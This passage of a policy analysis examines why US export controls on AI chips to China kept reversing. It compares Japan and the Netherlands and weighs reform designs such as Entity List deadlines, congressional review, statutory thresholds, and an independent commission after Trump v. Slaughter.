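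METI restored the earlier treatment of the three materials in March 2023. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) said that South Korea had improved its export controls and confirmed that Seoul would withdraw a complaint to the World Trade Organization. *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the withdrawal as given "in return". A diplomatic bargain explains the timing better than a sudden improvement in South Korean licensing.

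Japan therefore reversed a chip-related control without four departments sharing the licensing. But the reversal took 44 months, compared with about three for the H20. The United States wanted its two allies to cooperate, so American influence may have contributed to the settlement.

The Netherlands, where ASML makes lithography machines for advanced chips, looks steadier. Its minister for foreign trade has required national licences to export some of these machines since September 1, 2023. A new government announced a wider requirement a year later (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024), and the Dutch tightened the rules again in April 2025. The Global Trade Alert database lists no revocation date for the 2025 measure (*Government further expands export restrictions on advanced production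 equipment for semiconductors*).

The Dutch did reverse at least one smaller decision. In 2023 they partly revoked a licence that let ASML ship two types of machine to China, each costing €80 million to €90 million. The change affected a small number of customers. According to a Bloomberg report cited in DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024), the United States had pressed for the change.

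The Dutch record is hard to interpret because the Netherlands introduced its licence requirements under American pressure, according to Reuters. The 2024 expansion also partly replaced an American control with a Dutch one. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export two older models.

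American pressure on the Netherlands has continued. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would push allies to adopt American rules on chipmaking equipment and stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) quotes the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as saying his country "will not be dictated to". ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's sales to come from China, so without American pressure the Dutch government might have had good commercial reasons to loosen its rules. The stability of those rules may therefore owe little to having one ministry in charge.

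The Dutch controls also cover machines, while the American reversals concerned chips. A fairer comparison would be with the American rules on chipmaking machines, which the same four departments help administer. The known American pressure on the Dutch has consistently favored stricter rules, which suggests that the US government's aims were steadier for machines than for chips. If so, the departments shared authority over both products but policy was steady for only one, so shared authority can't by itself explain the difference.

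The United Kingdom adds little to the comparison. Its trade department issues export licences with advice from the foreign and defense ministries, in a milder version of the American system. Its national controls on advanced semiconductor technology date only from April 2024, so there has been little time to reverse them.

### First cause, amplifier or brake

Conflict between departments could affect the chip rules in three ways. It could cause a change that the president would not have made had his departments agreed. If he would have changed his mind anyway, a department that already wanted the change could make it bigger or faster. A department could also delay a change he has decided on.

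The best-documented effect of conflict between departments is delay. The State Department's review of the H200 licences and Lutnick's reported stalling both made policy change more slowly than the president seems to have wanted.

There is some evidence that Commerce has also amplified the swings. BIS published the H200 rule 38 days after Trump announced the decision, but it listed Megaspeed about six months after he first approved action on chip diversion. Commerce served the same president both times, but it acted much faster when the change loosened controls. The comparison is imperfect, because Megaspeed was under criminal investigation and Trump's first approval may not have named the company.

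No reversal of the AI chip rules is documented to have started with one department winning a dispute with another. The closest precedent is from 1996, when Commerce successfully appealed to President Clinton over satellites, but even that case is uncertain.

The most useful evidence would be the advice that departments gave Trump on the H20 chip in April and July 2025. Conflict would be the first cause if Defense persuaded him to impose the restriction and Commerce then persuaded him to lift it, but not if he promised the licences to Huang or to Chinese negotiators before asking any department. Records of the rare earth talks could show whether Chinese officials asked for the H20 by name.

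For the H200, investigators would need each department's dated recommendations on individual licences, because the totals that Congress has released show only the results. They would also need to know whether Commerce had drafted the new policy before Trump made his decision. An earlier draft would suggest that Commerce helped start the change or speed it up.

A change of Commerce Secretary would provide another test. Rogelberg cites a Reuters report from November 2026 that senior White House officials were considering whether to remove Lutnick. If a stricter successor took over and chip sales to China stopped while Trump's view stayed the same, that would suggest Commerce was a cause of the policy. If the sales continued as before, Trump's view would be the better explanation.

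## Designs for rules that outlast an administration

If President Trump's own views drove the reversals, a better division of work among the departments would not have prevented them, though it might have shortened the delays. To address both problems, reformers have proposed rearranging the departments and making it harder for a president to change the rules without Congress.

### The commitment problem

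A government that can change a rule at will can't convincingly promise to keep it. Economists call this the commitment problem. Even sincere officials may later find a good reason to break the promise, and their successors never made it.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used patents as an example in their 1977 article *Rules Rather than Discretion*. A government offers temporary monopolies to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, so the government has a reason to cancel the patent. Inventors who expect it to do so will invent less.

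Chip companies face a similar problem. Suppose a chipmaker could spend $500 million designing a chip that complies with the current export limits. It would take in $900 million if the limits still allow the sale when the chip is ready, and nothing if they don't. The project is worth starting only if the company thinks the rule has more than about a 56 percent chance of surviving until then (500 ÷ 900). A Commerce Secretary's statement that the rule is permanent won't change the company's estimate unless something makes the rule hard to undo.

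Foreign governments have the same difficulty when Washington asks them to police data centers in return for chips. Malaysia, for example, would have to pay for inspectors first and then trust the United States to keep approving chip sales.

A firmer commitment would not always serve American aims. If Chinese companies were certain they would never get American chips again, they would have more reason to invest in Chinese ones.

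### Research on what lasts

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe argued that the winners of a political fight know they will lose power one day. They therefore protect their agency from later politicians with detailed instructions, deadlines and independent boards, even if these make it work badly. Opponents who still have enough votes to matter insist on features that weaken the agency.

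Moe's evidence came from the histories of three agencies founded in the early 1970s. For example, when Congress set up workplace safety regulation, unions wanted the Labor Department to run it and business groups wanted an independent body. Congress let the department write and enforce the rules but gave a separate commission the power to hear employers' appeals.

David Lewis tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), using data on federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Congress was more likely to insulate a new agency from the president when the other party held the White House, and insulated agencies lasted longer. His 2002 article found that roughly 60 percent of the agencies created since 1946 no longer existed by 1997, and that the risk was higher after political turnover. These are correlations, and Congress may have insulated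 the agencies that already had the most support. An agency can also survive while its policy changes, as BIS did through every reversal of the chip rules.

Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller's *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994) compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. A telephone company can't take its cables away once it has laid them, so a government can attract investment with promises and then force prices down. Levy and Spiller found that many different regulatory procedures could attract investment if the rules limited the regulator's discretion, something limited the government's power to change the rules, and a court or similar body enforced both limits.

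The best tool varied by country. A British government with a majority in Parliament can easily change a statute, so Britain put its promises into the company's licence. The regulator could amend the licence only if the company consented or a competition body found a reason to. Chile, where changing a law was harder, used a detailed statute instead.

The comparison covers only five countries, but American chip policy meets none of the three conditions well. The 2018 Act gives the president very wide discretion, BIS can change its regulations without asking Congress, and the Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual court review.

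Executive orders are even weaker commitments, because a later president can revoke one with a signature. Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) examined orders from 1937 to 2013 and found that an order's survival depended partly on the conditions under which a president issued it and partly on later politics. Presidents were more likely to revoke an order if their views were far from those of the president who had signed it.

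Biden's order on frontier models lasted less than 15 months, while Clinton's 1995 order on licence disputes has lasted 31 years, through five changes of party in the White House. Clinton's order may have survived because it gives each department a right of appeal that its officials would not want to lose.

### Deadlines for Entity List votes

Congress could set a deadline for each step of an Entity List decision and make a listing take effect automatically if Commerce does nothing after the vote. The Senate's *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* (S. 4840) does only part of this.

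Under the bill, any department on the End-User Review Committee could propose a firm directly to the committee, which would have to vote within 30 days. The Commerce official who chairs the committee could no longer hold a proposal back. The chair could suspend the deadline for 15 days only if the department that proposed the firm agreed. A majority could add the firm, and the chair could not override the vote.

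But the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the result. The chair must notify the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, who "may implement" the decision. If Defense proposed listing a Chinese server maker on March 1, the committee would have to vote by March 31, or by April 15 with the extra time, but Commerce could then leave the listing unpublished for a year. As written, the bill would speed up only the vote, although Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation’s Entity List* (2026) quotes its sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn, as saying it would make the list "fast, decisive, and enforceable".

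Replacing "may" with "shall" would help, but officials often miss deadlines, so changing the default outcome would be more effective. Congress did this in a 1984 law on hazardous waste, which banned the land disposal of certain untreated wastes from fixed dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had first set treatment standards. Delay by the agency therefore led to the strictest outcome. Similarly, a listing could take effect 15 days after the committee's vote unless the President objected in writing. He could still hold it back to protect a trade truce, but he would have to take responsibility for doing so.

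The main risk is haste. Thirty days is not long to trace who owns a foreign company, and BIS's current rules require a unanimous committee vote, or an appeal, to remove a firm listed by mistake.

S. 4840 has been with the Senate Banking Committee since June 2026. According to The Lobby News' *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act*, an earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but never left the same committee. The new bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027.

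### Congressional review of chip sales

The AI OVERWATCH Act would involve Congress in individual sales of advanced AI chips. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 decision. According to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, the administration would have to notify Congress before approving sales of these chips to China and several other countries. Congress would then have 30 days to block a sale by joint resolution.

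The bill copies the law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that law, and none has blocked a sale (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). A president who wants the sale can veto the resolution. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so 34 senators are enough to sustain it.

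Congress has more influence before the formal notice. The State Department shows committee leaders a proposed arms sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before that notice, and generally waits if one of them objects. This custom depends on goodwill, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee's objection. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, doubts that the custom would work for chips under an administration that opposes the bill's purpose.

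Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed a bill in August 2025 that would bar advanced AI chips from going to China unless Congress passed a joint resolution for each shipment, with narrow exceptions, according to Congress.wiki. If Congress was too divided or busy to act, the chips would stay in the United States, whereas under Mast's bill they would go to China. Passing a law for every shipment would be so slow that Krishnamoorthi's bill would work almost like a ban.

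The U.S. Senate's April version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) relies on disclosure and contains no procedure for a joint resolution. At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed terms. It would also have to certify that the sale would not harm national security or American supplies of chips.

One of the certifications could stop sales without a vote in Congress. BIS would have to confirm that the government has no information indicating that the buyer has supported, supports or will support the military of a country such as China. It is hard to see how an official could sign that statement for Tencent, an approved H200 buyer, while it remained on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties.

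### Thresholds in a statute

The Senate bill would also write BIS's performance thresholds into law. Like BIS's rules, it would cover chips that score 4,800 or more, and it would add a limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth. The memory limit would cover Nvidia's H20, which scores below 4,800.

Chips that score 21,000 or more could not go to China. The same ban would apply to any data center chip that first went on sale after January 1, 2026 and scores 4,800 or more. BIS would therefore have to refuse a new chip that scored 5,000, but could license the H200, which is about three times as powerful. This odd result comes from an attempt to stop chipmakers from designing products just under a limit, as Nvidia did with the H20.

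BIS could not change these thresholds until 24 months after the administration had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. Any later change would need 30 days' consultation with Congress and a majority on the Operating Committee, which means three of its four departments, so Commerce could no longer set the thresholds alone. The bill leaves BIS its general power to require licences for weaker chips, so the freeze would mostly prevent BIS from loosening the controls.

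A formula would let a threshold change without giving officials any discretion. Congress uses one for company mergers. In 2000 it required companies to report most deals worth more than $50 million, and officials later began using the formula to adjust that threshold each year for economic growth. By 2025 the threshold had reached $126.4 million.

A good formula for chips is harder to find. If the limit were 30 percent of the score of the best American chip on sale, Nvidia could loosen the controls by improving its products. When the H200 was the best, the limit would have been 4,750 (0.3 × 15,832), very close to the real one. If Nvidia then released a chip four times as powerful, the limit would rise to about 19,000, and the H200 could go to China without a licence.

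Congress could instead tie the limit to the best chip that Chinese factories make in large numbers. The controls would then relax only for chips that China could already make. But officials would have to estimate China's output, which Commerce and Trump's AI adviser disagreed about in 2025.

### One licensing agency

In April 2010 Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, proposed a single agency to license both weapons and dual-use items, along with a single control list, one body to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. To illustrate the problem, he described a British C-17 transport plane that sat disabled in Australia for hours. The Australians had the part, but American law required them to get permission before making the repair.

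President Obama could create the enforcement center by executive order, but the single agency needed a law, and Congress never passed one. The 2018 Act kept the existing departments in the system.

A single agency would end disputes between departments over licences, which would help an exporter whose application is stuck at the State Department. But it would also remove reviewers who might notice that a buyer is a front for China's military. It would leave fewer veto players to slow a president down, so policy reversals might come faster.

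It would matter a great deal which department housed the agency. In Commerce, its main constituency would be exporters, and Howard Lutnick would have run it in 2026. In Defense, it might have refused most H200 licences, or approved them under a leader who wanted American chipmakers to keep exporting. Congress would be choosing between departments in advance, as it did when it gave State authority over satellite exports.

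Congress is now more interested in repairing BIS than in replacing it. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim would increase the bureau's funding and create technical advisory committees. The committees' advice could improve the thresholds but would not bind the Secretary.

### An independent commission after Trump v. Slaughter

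An independent commission once looked like the strongest way to protect rules from a new president. Congress could have given it five commissioners with staggered five-year terms and let the president remove them only for misconduct. With one term ending each year, a new president would not have appointed a majority until the third year.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses exports of reactors and nuclear fuel, is the closest precedent. In 1980 its members unanimously refused to license uranium for India's Tarapur reactors. President Carter overruled them, as the law allowed. The House voted to block the shipment, but the Senate let it go ahead by two votes. Even a legally independent commission therefore did not make the final decision on an important export.

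The Supreme Court has since removed most of that independence. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Slaughter sued, and a district court ruled for her under *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision. The Supreme Court then took the case before any appeals court had heard it (DLA Piper, 2026).

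On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president may now remove the heads of many other independent agencies at will.

The Court left a narrow exception. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the rule need not cover an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", according to National Law Review. A commission that granted chip licences and wrote binding rules would almost certainly exercise that power. One that only published advice might qualify, but it couldn't decide anything. In a separate case, the Court did not let Trump fire a Federal Reserve official, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Export licensing has little in common with central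 banking, so Congress probably couldn't rely on that ruling to protect a licensing commission.

Congress could still create a chip commission and require it to publish its votes and reasons. A president who wanted a different decision would then have to persuade the commissioners or dismiss them in public. The president would risk political backlash but face no legal barrier, and that risk did not stop Trump from dismissing Slaughter and Bedoya. The main chip bills before Congress would leave licensing with Commerce.

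### A permanent coordinating office

Congress could also create a White House office to settle disputes over technology controls, with its own staff, a director confirmed by the Senate, and a deadline for taking disagreements to the president. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in 2021, is a possible model. A president could not close such an office by reorganizing his staff, which is how Trump closed the National Security Council's technology directorate.

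However, a president can leave an office empty or ignore its director, who then has little leverage over a department's Secretary. In 2007 Congress created a White House coordinator for preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but President George W. Bush never appointed one.

The U.S. Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act is a smaller step that might work better. It would require Commerce to write the AI strategy with Defense, Energy, State and the White House science office, in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. They would have to state whether China would make fewer chips if it could buy American ones. Much of the argument for selling the H20 and H200 depended on the answer, and no one had required the departments to agree on one.

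The bill would also give them a reason to finish the strategy. It would cancel all existing licenses to sell the covered chips to China and freeze new ones until 14 days after Congress received the strategy. Commerce has usually favored sales, so its leaders would have the most to lose from delay. But officials at another department who opposed sales might drag out the drafting to keep the freeze in place.

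### The designs and three past decisions

The table applies each design to the State Department's hold on H200 licences, the Entity List additions that BIS left unpublished, and the end of the AI Diffusion rule. It assumes that the design was already in place and that the people involved had the same aims as they did in reality.

| Design | H200 hold, early 2026 | Unpublished listings, 2025–26 | AI Diffusion rule dropped, May 2025 |
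|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4840 as written | No change | No change, because the committee had already voted | No change |
| Deadlines with automatic publication | No change | Changed, unless the President objected | No change |
| Congressional review | Longer delay | No change | No change |
| Thresholds in a statute | No change | No change | Changed only if the statute also required worldwide licences |
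| One licensing agency | Shorter delay | Probably no change | No change |
| Independent commission, before *Slaughter* | Possible refusal of the sales | Possibly changed | Probably changed |
| Independent commission, after *Slaughter* | Probably no change | Probably no change | Probably no change |
| Permanent coordinating office | Possibly a shorter delay | Possibly an earlier decision by the President | No change, but perhaps an earlier replacement |

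Congressional review would have lengthened Nvidia's wait to sell the H200. If the departments had agreed on a licence on February 23, the sale could not have gone ahead until March 25. A single agency could have approved the licences sooner, but Chinese import controls would still have held up most of the chips.

Automatic publication would have had the clearest effect on the unpublished listings. If Lutnick alone was holding them back, DeepSeek and the others would have gone on the Entity List in 2025. If Trump wanted the pause, he would have had to object in writing, and the firms would have stayed off the list. Either way, the public would have known who made the decision.

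The AI Diffusion rule was the hardest to protect. Under the law before *Slaughter*, an independent commission with members appointed by Biden could have kept enforcing it in May 2025. Without such a commission, the rule would have needed a statute, but BIS published it only five days before Biden left office, and Congress was very unlikely to pass worldwide chip licensing in that time.

### When a lasting rule is wrong

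A rule can last without being good, and some of the changes that made the chip rules unstable may also have improved them. The Semiconductor Industry Association would say that ending the AI Diffusion rule was an improvement, while the rule's supporters would say that its removal left gaps that BIS took 18 months to close.

The harm a durable rule can do depends on how quickly it goes out of date. A chip threshold might work well for two years before new products or workarounds make it obsolete. If Congress leaves it in force for 14 years, about as long as the satellite law lasted, it is out of date for 12 of them, or 86% of the time. If BIS corrects it one year after it becomes obsolete, as it did with the link condition that the H800 avoided, it is out of date for one year in three, or 33% of the time. This calculation favors regulations over statutes, but it leaves out the risk that a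 president will use the freedom to change regulations to drop one that still works.

Khawam argues for putting a procedure into law instead of a fixed outcome. The arms sales law has lasted 50 years in very different conditions because it doesn't specify which weapons may go where. A statutory ban on particular chips could outlast the reasons for it because Congress is slow to repeal laws. But the arms sales law has never stopped a sale, so its durability may partly reflect how little it constrains presidents.

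Congress may also make a disputed decision permanent. The office of Senator Jim Banks, the AI OVERWATCH Act's lead sponsor in the Senate, says the bill codifies the controls in the January 2026 H200 rule (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The bill's limit of 21,000 for banned chips is the one BIS used when it opened H200 sales to case-by-case review. A later president who opposed H200 sales to China could still refuse licences, but one who wanted to allow sales of a chip just above that limit would need a change in the law or the consent of three departments.

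### The defense bill in December 2026

The chip bills with the best prospects are in the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The same route failed a year earlier for the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China. Senators Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed adding it to the defense bill in September 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025). The Senate passed it, but negotiators dropped it from the final bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

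The House passed its version of this year's defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). A week earlier, Senator Jim Banks's office had carried a news report that the Senate's version would include the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). China's embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

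Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach all three measures to the package. His was the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so the details could still differ from the earlier bills.

| Bill | What it would do, as reported on December 4 |
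|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers |
| Chip Security Act | Direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines in China, with 150 days for allies to adopt matching controls |

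Supporters chose the defense bill partly because Trump would find it hard to veto. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wanted the military spending so much that he would have to sign almost anything attached to it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected Trump to win some concessions in return.

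Nvidia's position has also weakened. At the Banking Committee's hearing on December 3, Banks accused the company of spending $5 million to lobby against his earlier bill and now claiming to support it, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

The reported ban on Blackwell sales may not outlast the administration it is meant to restrain. The April bill set no end date for its ban and would have frozen the thresholds for two years after the AI strategy reached Congress. If the new version becomes law in late December and lasts only the minimum 18 months, it will expire in June 2028, about seven months before Trump's term ends.
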